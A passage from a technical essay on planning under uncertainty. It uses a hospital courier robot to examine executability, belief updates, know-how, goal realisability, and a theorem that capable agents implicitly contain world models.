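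### The two steps

The first step is the test for strict executability, which requires the precondition to hold in every state the agent thinks possible. *Rollout Heuristics for Online Stochastic Contingent Planning* (2023) uses the same test to define which actions are applicable. Logics of action write $\mathrm{Poss}(a)$ for "action $a$ is possible" and $K\varphi$ for "the agent knows that $\varphi$". An agent knows a statement in this sense if the statement is true in every state it thinks possible, which is also how *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (2017) defines truth in a belief state. The first step is therefore

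$$K\,\mathrm{Poss}(a),\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad b\subseteq\mathrm{pre}(a).$$

If the agent has probabilities, the states it thinks possible are those with a probability above 0.

The second step updates the belief state. Let $R_a(s)$ be the set of possible results of doing $a$ in state $s$, and let $\mathrm{Obs}(a,o)$ be the states in which the agent could observe $o$ after doing $a$. For beliefs without probabilities, Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning about Action and Change*, give the rule

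$$b^{a,o}=\Big(\bigcup_{s\in b}R_a(s)\Big)\cap\mathrm{Obs}(a,o).$$

The agent collects every result the action could have had, then discards those that don't fit what it observed. With probabilities, the rule becomes

$$b^{a,o}(s')=\frac{P(o\mid s',a)\sum_{s}b(s)\,P(s'\mid s,a)}{P(o\mid b,a)},$$

where the denominator is the probability the agent gave to observing $o$. The action passes the second step if $b^{a,o}$ is in $\mathcal B$, the model's set of belief states, for every observation $o$ that can follow.

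Here is the check for the courier's main choices. The last row is an action that fails the first step.

| Belief state | Action | Precondition holds in every possible state? | Belief states that can follow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| hall, 5 units, lock unknown | check door A | yes | hall, 4 units, unlocked; hall, 4 units, locked |
| hall, 4 units, door A unlocked | go through door A | yes | ward, 2 units, unlocked |
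| hall, 4 units, door A locked | go through door B | yes | ward, 0 units, locked |
| hall, 5 units, lock unknown | go through door A | no, because the door may be locked | |

The second step is easy to pass if $\mathcal B$ contains every non-empty set of states, but designers often include only the belief states they expect. If the sensor on door A occasionally returned no reading, the courier could be in the hall with 4 units and still not know whether the door was locked. A designer who had planned only for "unlocked" and "locked" would have left out this belief state, and the courier would have no instructions for it.

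The second step can't replace the first. If an action is impossible in a state $s$, $R_a(s)$ is empty, so $s$ adds nothing to the union. When the courier goes through door A without checking, the update rule gives a single belief state, in which the robot is in the ward with 3 units and the door is unlocked. This is correct once the robot has arrived, because it could only have got there through an unlocked door, but as a prediction it leaves out the one day in five when the alarm goes off.

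Two of the logics discussed below have update rules that work this way. *Representing Plausible Beliefs about States, Actions, and Processes* (Klassen, 2021) describes a rule from Scherl and Levesque that keeps only situations in which the action was possible. *A Dynamic Preference Logic for reasoning about Agent Programming* (Souza, Vieira and colleagues, 2019) does the same with possible worlds. A designer who uses these rules to look ahead must test the precondition separately. *Causal Belief Decomposition for Planning with Sensing* (2019) makes this test explicit by counting a course of events as possible only if each action is applicable in every state of the current belief and the next belief is non-empty.

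### Checking a whole plan

The two steps extend from single actions to plans. Let $[a]\varphi$ mean that $\varphi$ holds after action $a$. For a sequence of actions $\delta$, Belle (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans*, defines executability one action at a time:

$$\mathrm{Exec}(\langle\rangle)=\text{true},\qquad \mathrm{Exec}(a\cdot\delta)=\mathrm{Poss}(a)\land[a]\,\mathrm{Exec}(\delta).$$

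The empty sequence is always executable, and a longer one is executable if its first action is possible and the rest is executable afterwards. The agent knows it can carry out the plan $\delta$ if $K\,\mathrm{Exec}(\delta)$ is true, meaning the plan is executable in every state the agent thinks possible.

A plan can be executable without the agent knowing it. One of Belle's examples is a robot that can pick up an object, cool it rapidly to make it fragile, and drop it to break it. Rapid cooling works only on metal. The object is metal, so the robot could carry out all three actions, but it doesn't know what the object is made of. Strict executability rules out the plan until someone tells the robot that the object is metal or the robot finds out for itself.

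The courier's check supplies a missing fact of this kind. Let $SF(a)$ mean that the sensing result of $a$ is positive, so that for the check it is true exactly when door A is unlocked. The logic Belle uses has the law

$$[a]K\varphi\equiv\big(SF(a)\land K(SF(a)\rightarrow[a]\varphi)\big)\lor\big(\neg SF(a)\land K(\neg SF(a)\rightarrow[a]\varphi)\big).$$

The agent knows $\varphi$ after the action exactly when it knew beforehand that $\varphi$ would follow from the result it gets. The courier knows from the start that if the check is positive, it will be able to go through door A. On a day when the door is unlocked, the check is positive, so the courier then knows that it can go through.

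A plan with branches must pass the first step at every point in every branch, using the belief state the agent would have there. *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions* (2014) points out that plans covering all possible future observations can be prohibitively large. An agent can instead test each precondition just before acting and plan again after each observation. This takes much less computation, but the designer hasn't shown in advance that the agent will always have a usable belief state or a good action left.

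### When the agent is certain and wrong

A courier that fully trusts yesterday's note that door A was unlocked passes the first step but sometimes sets off the alarm. It expects a utility of 10 but gets 8 on average.

The false certainty also removes the courier's reason to check the door on the days when checking would help. It believes that checking first would lead to the same delivery and return, but with 1 unit less battery at the end.

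Strict executability prevents such failures if the actual state $s$ is one of the states the agent thinks possible, because $s\in b$ and $b\subseteq\mathrm{pre}(a)$ imply $s\in\mathrm{pre}(a)$. Belle's logic doesn't require the actual state to be among them, so an agent can know, in the logic's sense, that a plan is executable when it isn't. Belle notes that one can also require $\mathrm{Exec}(\delta)$ to be true in the real world. A designer who knows the facts can test this, but the agent can't, because it can check only its beliefs.

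Klassen reports Scherl and Levesque's proof that if the actual state is among the states the agent considers possible at the start, it remains among them after any number of possible actions. They assume that the agent has the right model of what each action requires, does and reveals. A courier that has the right beliefs about the doors but underestimates how much battery door B uses could still choose an action it can't finish.

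Some theories require only that an agent's plans fit its beliefs. Singh's book chapter *Intentions* reports the philosopher Michael Bratman's requirement that an agent's plans should be executable if its beliefs are correct. The courier with the old note meets this requirement every day, even when it sets off the alarm.

Souza and colleagues also let an agent intend a plan only if it believes the plan's precondition, but they use a weaker notion of belief. An agent believes whatever is true in the *most plausible* of the worlds it considers possible. A courier that found the note convincing but not conclusive could believe door A was unlocked and still think it might be locked. It could then intend to go through door A, although the action would not be strictly executable.

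### Observations the agent had ruled out

If a courier is certain that door A is unlocked but then hears the alarm, no state it thought possible could have produced that observation, so $b^{a,o}$ is empty. If beliefs are probabilities, the denominator in the update rule is 0, so the new belief is undefined. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues define a belief state as a non-empty set, so in their framework the courier then has no belief state.

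This violates action closure if we use the facts to decide which observations can follow, because the alarm can, but not if we use the courier's beliefs, which rule the alarm out. A designer who wants to find such problems should use the facts where they are known, because a check based on the courier's beliefs can't reveal an observation that those beliefs exclude.

If a program ignored the problem and stored the empty set, the agent would know everything, including that every action was possible, because every statement is true in all the members of an empty set. Every action would then pass the first step, and the program could behave very badly. The rule that the next belief must be non-empty prevents this, but it doesn't determine what the agent should believe instead. Belle sets this question aside and considers only sensing that makes the agent more certain.

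One approach is to rank the possible states in advance by how plausible they are. Klassen builds on work by Shapiro and others in which each situation has a plausibility level and the agent believes what is true in the most plausible situations it still thinks possible. Observations rule out situations. If they rule out all the most plausible ones, the agent bases its beliefs on the next most plausible.

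In Klassen's example, an agent thinks it has just picked up a coffee cup from a table, then senses that its hand is empty. The cup may never have been there, the agent's grip may have failed, or someone else may have taken the cup first. The agent finds a failed grip most plausible, so it believes that. When it then senses that the table is empty too, it has to give up this explanation and comes to believe that someone took the cup. To rank situations by plausibility, Klassen counts the abnormal features of each and treats those with fewer as more plausible. Abnormalities can also have different priorities, so one extraordinary event can count for more than several ordinary ones.

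Because of the note, the courier could rank "unlocked" as most plausible and "locked" as less plausible. If it checked the door and found it locked, it would then believe the door was locked and use door B. But ranking helps only with possibilities the designer included. If every situation in the ranking conflicts with what the agent observes, the belief state is empty again.

The other solution is to avoid giving any possibility a probability of 0. Suppose the courier thinks the note is right with probability 0.99, and uses the free check from earlier that is right nine times in ten. The table shows how its belief changes if the check keeps reporting "locked":

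| Reports of "locked" | Probability that door A is unlocked |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.12 |

After two reports, door B has the higher expected utility, because trying door A is better only if the probability that door A is unlocked exceeds 0.6. If the courier had initially assigned that probability a value of 1, no number of reports would have lowered it.

Both solutions keep a state where door A is locked among those the agent thinks possible, so going through door A is no longer strictly executable. A courier that can recover from a misleading note therefore can't use the note to satisfy the strict test. It can either accept the most plausible state as good enough, as Souza and colleagues' agents do, or look at the door.

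### Knowing how to act

An agent may also know that an action is possible without knowing how to do it. Moore (1985), in *A Formal Theory Of Knowledge and Action*, observes that before an agent without complete knowledge adopts a plan, it must consider whether the plan's physical prerequisites are satisfied and whether it has all the information it needs to carry the plan out.

The usual example is a safe. Suppose the courier has to leave a drug in a locked safe whose combination it doesn't know. It is at the safe and can turn the dial to any number. Suppose also that the model includes the action "dial the combination", with the precondition that the courier is at the safe and the safe has a combination. This precondition holds in every state the courier thinks possible, so the action passes the first step even though the courier doesn't know which numbers to dial.

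The difference is in the order of two symbols. Let $\mathrm{Comb}(x)$ mean that $x$ is the combination. The courier knows that a combination exists, but there is no combination that it knows to be the right one:

$$K\,\exists x\,\mathrm{Comb}(x)\quad\text{is true, but}\quad\exists x\,K\,\mathrm{Comb}(x)\quad\text{is false.}$$

Klassen illustrates the same distinction with knowing that there is a spy and knowing who the spy is.

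A modeller can avoid the problem by including only actions that the agent can identify, such as "dial 17, 42, 63". The courier can carry out any of these, but only the correct combination opens the safe. Three numbers from 0 to 99 give a million possibilities, and trying them all at ten seconds each would take about 116 days. If the safe locked permanently after three wrong attempts, the chance of opening it would be three in a million. Goal realisability is then the axiom that fails, which seems right, because the courier can turn the dial but can't reliably open the safe.

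The courier's doors raise a similar problem if the instruction is "go through door A if it is unlocked and door B otherwise", without a check. This instruction selects an action that works in every state. It would score 9.2, the same as the check-first policy, and leave one more unit of battery on either kind of day. But the robot can't follow it, because it doesn't know which action the instruction selects. Policies as defined here depend only on what the agent has observed, so they can't include such an instruction.

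Other definitions need an extra condition. In an account by Lespérance and others that Klassen starts from, a policy $\pi$ selects an action in each situation, whether or not the agent can tell which situation it is in. An agent can achieve a goal with $\pi$ only if it also knows at every step which action $\pi$ selects,

$$\exists a\;K\big(\pi(\text{now})=a\big),$$

and eventually knows that it has achieved the goal. It needn't know in advance how many steps this will take. Someone can know how to cut down a tree without knowing how many chops it needs, as long as they can see whether it is still standing.

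Klassen adapts this account to agents that may have false beliefs. There must be some policy that the agent believes will work, and every such policy must actually work. Without the second condition, the agent might know of a good policy and choose a bad one. The courier with the old note believes that it can deliver the parcel through door A and also through door B. If door A is locked, only the second belief is true, so on Klassen's definition the courier doesn't know how to deliver the parcel. If it chose between the doors at random, it would fail half the time.

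An agent that knows how to do something in this sense always believes that it knows how. But an agent with false beliefs can also believe it knows how when it doesn't, so its self-assessment can be wrong. For example, asking the courier whether it knows how to deliver the parcel would not reveal the problem with the note.

Beliefs about know-how can also change as events unfold. In one of Klassen's examples, a restaurant customer believes that ordering lasagna is a way to get it. The waiter then greets the customer so strangely that the customer doubts the waiter's competence and expects a random dish. The customer can still order lasagna, but no longer believes that doing so will lead to getting it.

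### Three ways to design the agent

A designer can respond to uncertain preconditions by permitting only strictly executable actions. The designer can also make every action available in every state and treat failure as a possible outcome. This is the usual approach in partially observable decision processes, the standard probabilistic model of an agent that can't see the state directly. A third option is to make the agent check every uncertain precondition before it acts.

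For the courier, the comparison depends on how much battery the check uses. If the check uses 1 unit, checking and then choosing a door scores $0.8\cdot10+0.2\cdot6=9.2$. If it uses 2, the robot has 3 units left, so it can deliver through door A without returning but can't get through door B, and the score falls to $0.8\cdot6+0.2\cdot0=4.8$. Trying door A unchecked still scores 8, and choosing door B still scores 6.

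| Design | Check uses 1 unit | Check uses 2 units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permit only strictly executable actions | 9.2, by checking first | 6, through door B |
| Make every action available and model failure | 9.2, by checking first | 8, by trying door A |
| Always check first | 9.2 | 4.8 |

When the check uses 1 unit, following the strict rule doesn't lower the robot's score. If the door is unlocked with probability $p$, checking first scores $6+4p$ and trying the door scores $10p$, so checking first is at least as good for every $p$. When the check uses 2 units, a robot that follows the strict rule picks door B and scores 6, although it could have scored 8.

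The loss from the strict rule grows as the robot becomes more confident that door A is unlocked. If door A were unlocked on 999 days in 1,000, trying it would score 9.99 on average, but the rule would still send the robot through door B for 6. A robot with the free check that is right nine times in ten could never use door A under this rule, however many "unlocked" results it got, because its probability that the door is unlocked would never reach 1.

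The second design never does worse than the others if its model is right, because the agent can still choose a strictly executable policy or check first when that is best. But besides the list of possible states that the strict rule needs, it needs probabilities and a correct description of each failure. If door A were unlocked only half the time, a robot that believed the figure was 0.8 would still try it when a check used 2 units, and would score 5 instead of 6.

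A modeller can also easily misdescribe what happens when an action fails. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues give the example of deleting a file that may not exist. The modeller can forbid the action when there is no file, or allow it and specify that it changes nothing. The second description is reasonable for many file systems, but it would be wrong for door A. If the modeller specified that trying a locked door changed nothing, the robot would plan to try door A and use door B if that failed. This plan would score 9.2 in the model, but its real score would be 8 because the alarm would end the run on one day in five.

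The right choice also depends on how much the hospital wants to avoid an alarm. The scores above count an alarm as no worse than a failed delivery. With the extra penalty of 10 considered earlier, door A would lose its advantage over door B, and with a larger penalty the strict rule would choose correctly.

A compromise is to permit an action if its precondition is likely enough to hold. This avoids excessive caution but causes a problem when an action has several preconditions. Klassen notes that an agent that believes everything above some level of probability may believe two statements separately without believing both together. Suppose the threshold is 0.85 and an action requires two independent conditions, each with probability 0.9. Each condition meets the threshold, but the probability that both hold is only 0.81. The risk of failure also grows with the length of a plan. If 20 actions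 each have an independent 99% chance of being possible, the chance that all of them are is about 82%.

### Why actions fail in practice

How much these choices matter depends on how often and why actions fail. A single failure rate can be misleading because it may combine three different problems.

| Failure | Courier example | What would prevent it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malformed request | The robot asks to use door C, which doesn't exist | Compare each request with the list of valid actions |
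| False precondition | The robot tries door A when it is locked | Find out whether the precondition is true |
| The world changed after the check | A porter locks door A after the robot has checked it | Check later, or combine the check and the action |

A software agent makes a malformed request when, for example, it calls a tool without a required argument. A program can catch this error without knowing anything about the state of the world. It can't catch a false precondition this way, because the request itself is valid.

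Spera (2026) reports in *Safety is Non-Compositional* that, of 900 recorded multi-tool task sequences from two public benchmarks, 42.6% (about 383) contained a step that required several preconditions to hold at once. For example, booking a flight might require both a price comparison and a visa check. A baseline planner that ordered the steps without representing these joint requirements violated them in 38.2% of these cases, or about 146 of the 900 sequences if each sequence counts as one case.

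These figures suggest that joint preconditions are common enough for a planner to need a way to represent them. They don't measure how often an agent recovers from a mistake, or how often language-model agents fail, since the baseline was a simple planner. Spera's own planner had no violations because it is designed to carry out a step only when all its recorded requirements are present, but it would still fail if the record left out a requirement. Spera works for a company that has a provisional patent on the method.

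Another limitation of the model is that anything an agent gains stays available forever. The model can represent a visa check that must come before a booking, but not a battery that runs down or a door that someone locks again. Its guarantee therefore can't cover failures that occur because the world changed after a check.

To see how much such changes can matter, suppose a porter locks door A with probability $\varepsilon$ in the time between a successful check and the robot's arrival at the door. Checking first, with a check that uses 1 unit, then scores

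$$0.8\,(1-\varepsilon)\cdot10+0.2\cdot6=9.2-8\varepsilon.$$

If a robot that doesn't stop to check gets through before the porter can act, checking is better only when $\varepsilon$ is below 0.15. When $\varepsilon$ is above 0.4, even door B is better than checking. Under the strict rule, a robot that knew about the porter could never use door A, because he might have locked it after the check. A robot that didn't know about him would consider going through door A strictly executable and would sometimes set off the alarm.

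Leaving the porter out is an example of the qualification problem, the difficulty of listing every condition an action needs to have its normal effect. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues illustrate it with a light switch that does nothing because a war has destroyed the power line. They argue that any model has this problem, because every model leaves things out. Under the strict rule, actions that pass the check will sometimes fail if the designer leaves out rare conditions, but if the designer includes them all, the agent will rarely be certain that any action is possible.

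Robots and software agents can deal with some of this by monitoring what happens as they act. The agent compares each observation with what it expected and changes its beliefs or its plan when the two differ. Monitoring helps most when a failure is visible and does little damage. If a program tries to delete a missing file and gets an error message, it learns that the file is missing and has wasted only one call. If the courier sets off the alarm, it learns that the door was locked, but it can't use the information because the run is over.

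Recovery can matter as much as the failure rate. Suppose a task needs 30 calls and each has an independent 2% chance of failing. If any failure ruins the task, the agent succeeds about 55% of the time. If it recovers from nine failures in ten, it succeeds about 94% of the time. For an agent that usually recovers, trying an action can be a sensible way to find out whether it is possible. The hospital could make this approach sensible for the courier robot too by replacing the alarm on door A with a latch that stays shut when locked. If trying the latch used no battery, the robot could try door A first and fall back on door B, scoring 9.2 without a separate check.

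## What follows when all three axioms hold, and when one fails

Any two of the three axioms can hold while the third fails. For example, an agent can base its preferences on utility and choose only actions it can carry out, but still have a goal it can't achieve. Even when all three hold, whether the agent achieves its goals also depends on what its utility function rewards.

### Why no axiom follows from the other two

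Suppose the courier knows that door A is locked, and its only goal is to deliver the parcel and return. No policy achieves this on 5 units of battery, so goal realisability fails. Utility maximisation still holds because the courier ranks outcomes by its utilities of 10, 6 and 0, and so goes through door B and delivers without returning. Action closure also holds because the courier can carry out every action this requires.

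The courier from the money pump violates preference by utility. Its preferences between ward, laboratory and pharmacy jobs form a cycle, so no utility function can represent them, and whichever job it picks, it would rather have one of the others. Yet if every door is open and its battery is full, it can achieve any of its three goals, one for completing each job, using only actions it can carry out.

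Judged by the facts, action closure fails when the courier trusts yesterday's note that door A is unlocked but someone has since locked it. The courier could still achieve its goal of delivery through door B, but it chooses door A because that maximises expected utility given its beliefs. Judged by those beliefs, all three axioms hold, even though the alarm goes off.

### What the axioms guarantee together

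Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, contrast planning agents, which succeed if they satisfy a given goal, with decision-theoretic agents, which have a utility measure but no explicit goals. The two standards agree when utility is the probability of reaching the goal.

Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies the agent can carry out from its belief state $b_0$, and let

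$$u(\pi)=P(\pi\text{ reaches }G\mid b_0).$$

If $\Pi$ is finite and some policy $\pi^*$ in it has $u(\pi^*)=1$, then every utility-maximising policy reaches $G$ with probability 1. The proof uses each premise once:

1. By action closure, every policy the agent may choose is in $\Pi$. The agent can therefore follow it as written, and $u(\pi)$ is its chance of success.
2. Because $\Pi$ is finite, at least one policy has the highest utility, so the agent has a best option to choose.
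3. By goal realisability, in its strong form, $\Pi$ contains $\pi^*$.
4. By preference by utility, the agent chooses a policy $\hat\pi$ with $u(\hat\pi)\ge u(\pi^*)=1$. No probability exceeds 1, so $u(\hat\pi)=1$.

Finiteness is unnecessary here, because $\pi^*$ is a best option. Finiteness matters when the agent can't be certain of success. Suppose the courier must deliver with at least 1 unit left, and must also return if door A is unlocked. It can repeat the free check, which is right nine times in ten. Its chance of success is 80% with no checks, 90% with one, 95.4% with two and 97.2% with three. The goal is realisable at every threshold below 1, but no policy is best, because one or two more checks would always raise the chance of success.

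Goal realisability and action closure must also hold for the same policies. Suppose the courier has the same goal but only its original check, which uses 1 unit, and door A has a latch that stays shut when locked instead of an alarm. If trying the latch uses no battery, the courier can succeed every day by trying door A and using door B if A is locked. But if a strict rule forbids trying a door that may be locked, the best it can do is go straight through door B, because checking would use up the spare unit. This achieves the goal only when door A is locked, one day in five. Goal realisability holds for the policies that include trying the latch, and action closure holds for the policies the rule permits, yet the courier usually fails.

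The probabilities in $u$ come from the agent's beliefs, but they needn't be accurate. The courier's runs have limited length, so a policy with success probability 1 succeeds in every state the courier thinks possible. A courier that thought door A was unlocked only half the time would still choose a policy that was certain to deliver. However, the actual state must be among those the courier thinks possible, so the result doesn't apply to the courier that trusts yesterday's note.

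### When maximising utility means missing the goal

The result can fail if the agent's utility depends on anything besides reaching the goal. The comparison of designs showed that when checking door A uses 2 units and the courier may try the door unchecked, doing so has the highest expected utility. A courier that maximises expected utility therefore tries door A unchecked and fails to deliver with probability 0.2, although it could have delivered for certain through door B.

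A strict rule against trying a door that may be locked would prevent this failure but doesn't solve the general problem. Suppose a check uses 1 unit again, and a detour means that going through door B now takes 5 units. If the courier checks and finds door A unlocked, it can still make the round trip. If it finds the door locked, its remaining 4 units aren't enough for door B. Checking first is therefore worth $0.8\cdot10+0.2\cdot0=8$, more than the 6 for going through door B. The courier uses only strictly executable actions, its beliefs are correct and delivery is strongly realisable, but it fails to deliver one day in five.

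The courier in these examples prefers every run that delivers the parcel to every run that doesn't, so this preference doesn't ensure that an agent maximises its chance of reaching the goal either. *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability* makes the same point about a model called GUBS, which also gives runs that reach the goal priority over runs that don't.

Freire and Delgado (2017), in *GUBS*, who proposed the model, calculate how large the sacrifice can be. They add a constant $K$ for reaching the goal to a utility that depends on the cost of the run and lies between $U_{\min}$ and $U_{\max}$. If policy $\pi$ reaches the goal with probability $P$, the agent can prefer a policy with a lower probability $P'$ only if

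$$\frac{P'}{P}>\frac{K}{K+U_{\max}-U_{\min}}.$$

The same reasoning applies to the courier, with $K=6$ for delivery and up to 4 more for returning. Only a policy that delivers with probability above 0.6 can beat one that is certain to deliver, and trying door A delivers with probability 0.8. The courier would choose door B if delivery were worth more than 16 and returning still added 4. If door A were unlocked on 999 days in 1,000, that threshold would rise to 3,996. Freire and Delgado note that no single $K$ is large enough for every problem.

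Discounting can have this effect even when the agent values only the goal. Suppose a delivery loses 10% of its value for every minute it takes, and door B takes three minutes longer than door A. A certain delivery through door B is worth about 0.73 times as much as a delivery through door A, so the courier prefers a 0.8 chance of delivering through door A. Freire and Delgado prove that for any fixed discount rate, there is some problem in which the agent prefers a policy less likely to reach the goal.

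Missing a goal this way can be reasonable. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) describes someone who has bought a ticket for a concert in another city and remembers it only on the day. A business jet would almost guarantee arriving on time. An ordinary flight with a layover is much cheaper but risks a missed connection. Missing the concert would waste only the price of the ticket, so a rational agent takes the ordinary flight.

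However, a penalty for failure can make the agent prefer a state where success is impossible to one where it is possible. Suppose that failing costs 100, and that in some state the only action costs 1.01 and reaches the goal with probability 0.01, failing otherwise. The expected cost is $1.01+0.99\cdot100=100.01$, which is more than the cost of certain failure. Kolobov and colleagues avoid this by letting the agent accept the penalty and give up whenever the expected cost of continuing is at least as high. The agent may then give up on a goal it had some chance of reaching.

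### What an impossible goal does to a two-valued utility

If no policy can reach $G$, a utility of 1 for success and 0 for failure gives every policy an expected utility of 0. Every policy is then optimal, so maximising expected utility rules none of them out. A courier that knows door A is locked, and values only delivery followed by return, is indifferent between delivering through door B, staying in the hall and driving in circles. If it may try door A, it is also indifferent to setting off the alarm.

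A designer can use this tie to identify in advance the dead ends, the states from which the goal is unreachable. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) assigns a cost of −1 to reaching the goal and 0 to everything else. The dead ends are then exactly the states from which the lowest possible total cost is 0.

Indifference can also arise partway through a run. If the courier checks door A and finds it locked, delivery with return becomes impossible, and from then on this utility is the same whether or not the parcel reaches the ward. Checking door A first and trying it unchecked also tie, despite the alarm, because both succeed with probability 0.8.

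Planners often minimise the expected cost of reaching the goal instead, which runs into a similar problem. The usual model assumes that some policy reaches the goal with probability 1 from every state. Kolobov and colleagues point out that without such a policy, every policy may have infinite expected cost, so the agent cannot use it to choose between them. They propose maximising the probability of reaching the goal and using expected cost to break ties.

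*Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) explains that the tie-breaker counts only the cost of runs that reach the goal, so it can favour policies the designer wouldn't want. For the courier's battery, it favours trying door A, which uses 4 units when it succeeds, over checking first, which uses 5. The courier would therefore risk the alarm to save battery. If the goal is impossible from the start, no run counts and every policy still ties. A variant also counts the cost of failed runs up to the point where the goal becomes unreachable, and lets the agent give up there. Under this variant, the courier would stay in the hall with the parcel. To make it deliver through door B, the designer has to assign some value to delivery without return.

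### A theorem about agents that only come close

The assumption that an agent always chooses a best policy is strong. In *General agents need world models*, Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) assume only that an agent does reasonably well compared with the best policy on many goals. They prove that anyone who can question such an agent can reconstruct a model of its environment from its choices. The full proof is in *General agents contain world models*, the same work under another title.

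The environment has finitely many states, which the agent can see, and at least two actions. The probability $p$ that an action leads from one state to another never changes, and the agent can get from any state to any other. Goals are more general than sets of states. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, each of which the agent must achieve now, at the next step or eventually, and it can offer a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. An agent has failure rate at most $\delta$ up to depth $n$ if, for every goal $\psi$ of depth $n$ or less,

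$$P(\text{the agent achieves }\psi)\;\ge\;(1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi}P(\pi\text{ achieves }\psi).$$

The theorem is that for a deterministic agent of this kind with $n>1$ and $\delta<1$, the agent's policy determines an estimate $\hat p$ of every transition probability $p$, with

$$|\hat p-p|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof works by offering the agent bets. We first need to change the courier's world, because its battery never recharges and the alarm ends the run. Suppose that someone recharges the robot, resets the alarm and brings a new parcel every night, and that the robot can see whether door A is locked. Each morning the door is unlocked with probability 0.8, independently of other days. The robot's goal is either to turn left now and have door A unlocked on at most $k$ of the next ten mornings, or to turn right now and have it unlocked on more than $k$ of them.

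The robot can't influence the lock, so only the direction the robot turns matters. The chance of at most 7 unlocked mornings is 32%, and the chance of at most 8 is 62%. An optimal robot therefore turns right for every $k$ up to 7 and left from 8 onwards. Someone who asked about each $k$ and saw where the robot switched would estimate the probability as $8/10$. For other transitions, the agent must be able to reach every state because it has to keep returning to the same state to repeat the same action.

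A less competent robot can switch at the wrong point, since it may choose the less likely side of a bet if that side is at least $1-\delta$ times as likely as the other. The table shows what this does to the estimate:

| Permitted failure rate $\delta$ | Possible estimates from ten mornings | Largest error the theorem allows, ten mornings | Largest error the theorem allows, 1,000 mornings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
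| 0 | 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.013 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 or 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.018 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 to 1 | 0.40 | 0.040 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 to 1 | no limit | 0.13 |

Longer goals can make up for a higher failure rate. By the theorem's bound, a robot with $\delta=0.99$ reveals as much over 1,000 mornings as a perfect robot does over ten. At $\delta=1$ every agent meets the definition, so the theorem implies nothing about them. It also implies nothing about agents that are good only at goals they must achieve with their next action. *General agents contain world models* proves that even an optimal agent of that kind need not reveal anything about the probabilities.

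An agent that acts at random reaches this limit sooner. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* extends the theorem to such agents, but only for $\delta<\tfrac12$. A robot that tossed a coin for every bet would win half the time, which is always at least half the best possible chance, yet we could learn nothing about the door from its choices.

The bound on the failure rate also has to hold for every goal the proof uses, which is demanding. *General agents contain world models* reports an experiment in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where every reported agent failed completely at some goals. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and it improved as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a version of the result for agents whose failure rate is low on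 average. Longer goals help less in this version, because its bound on the average error never falls below the average failure rate.

### What the theorem assumes about the three axioms

Action closure follows from how the theorem models the environment. Every action is available in every state and always leads to another state in the model. Since the agent sees the state, its belief state never contains more than one possibility. The model would have to include finding a door locked as a possible result of trying to open it.

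The extension to random agents also covers agents that can't see the state. Once such an agent has placed its bet, moving at random will eventually bring it back to the right state, so it needs no further observations and may win without ever finding out. It still has to know the probabilities to bet well. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* warns that the result might fail if the agent also had to be quick, because moving at random would no longer be optimal. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, instead assume that the environment restarts at intervals, so one can test the agent repeatedly from the same situation.

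Goal realisability holds for simple goals and doesn't matter for the others. An agent that can get from any state to any other can reach any given state with probability 1 by trying repeatedly. But the probability that door A is unlocked on all ten mornings can't exceed 11%, whatever the robot does. The definition of the failure rate allows for this by comparing the agent with the best possible policy. If a goal is impossible, any behaviour satisfies the inequality because both sides are 0.

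The theorem relaxes preference by utility more than the other two axioms. With $\delta=0$, the agent maximises a two-valued utility for whichever goal someone gives it. With a higher $\delta$, it only has to come close to the maximum, like a satisficer whose standard depends on the best available policy. If a goal is certainly achievable, the agent achieves it with probability at least $1-\delta$, which is a weaker form of the result proved earlier. The agent also needs no preferences between goals, so the courier with cyclic preferences over jobs could meet the definition if it did well at whichever job it got.

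In return, the theorem gives something that preference by utility doesn't. Savage's theorem also derives probabilities from an agent's choices, but they are the agent's own, and they may be wrong. Here they have to be close to the true ones, because an agent with badly wrong beliefs would lose too many bets. A courier certain that door A is always unlocked would bet on ten unlocked mornings out of ten, which has an 11% chance, when the other side has an 89% chance. Its failure rate on that goal is 88%. (The theorem doesn't show that the agent plans with the model, only that its policy contains the information.)

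Rare events are the exception, and they matter for action closure. Suppose door A is locked only one morning in 1,000, and the courier is certain it is never locked. The courier still makes the best choice on every such bet covering up to 692 mornings, because the door is more likely than not to be unlocked on all of them. If a failure rate of 50% is permitted, the mistake can stay hidden for about 1,100 mornings. The courier could do well on every bet about the door for years ahead, and still set off the alarm the first time someone locked it.
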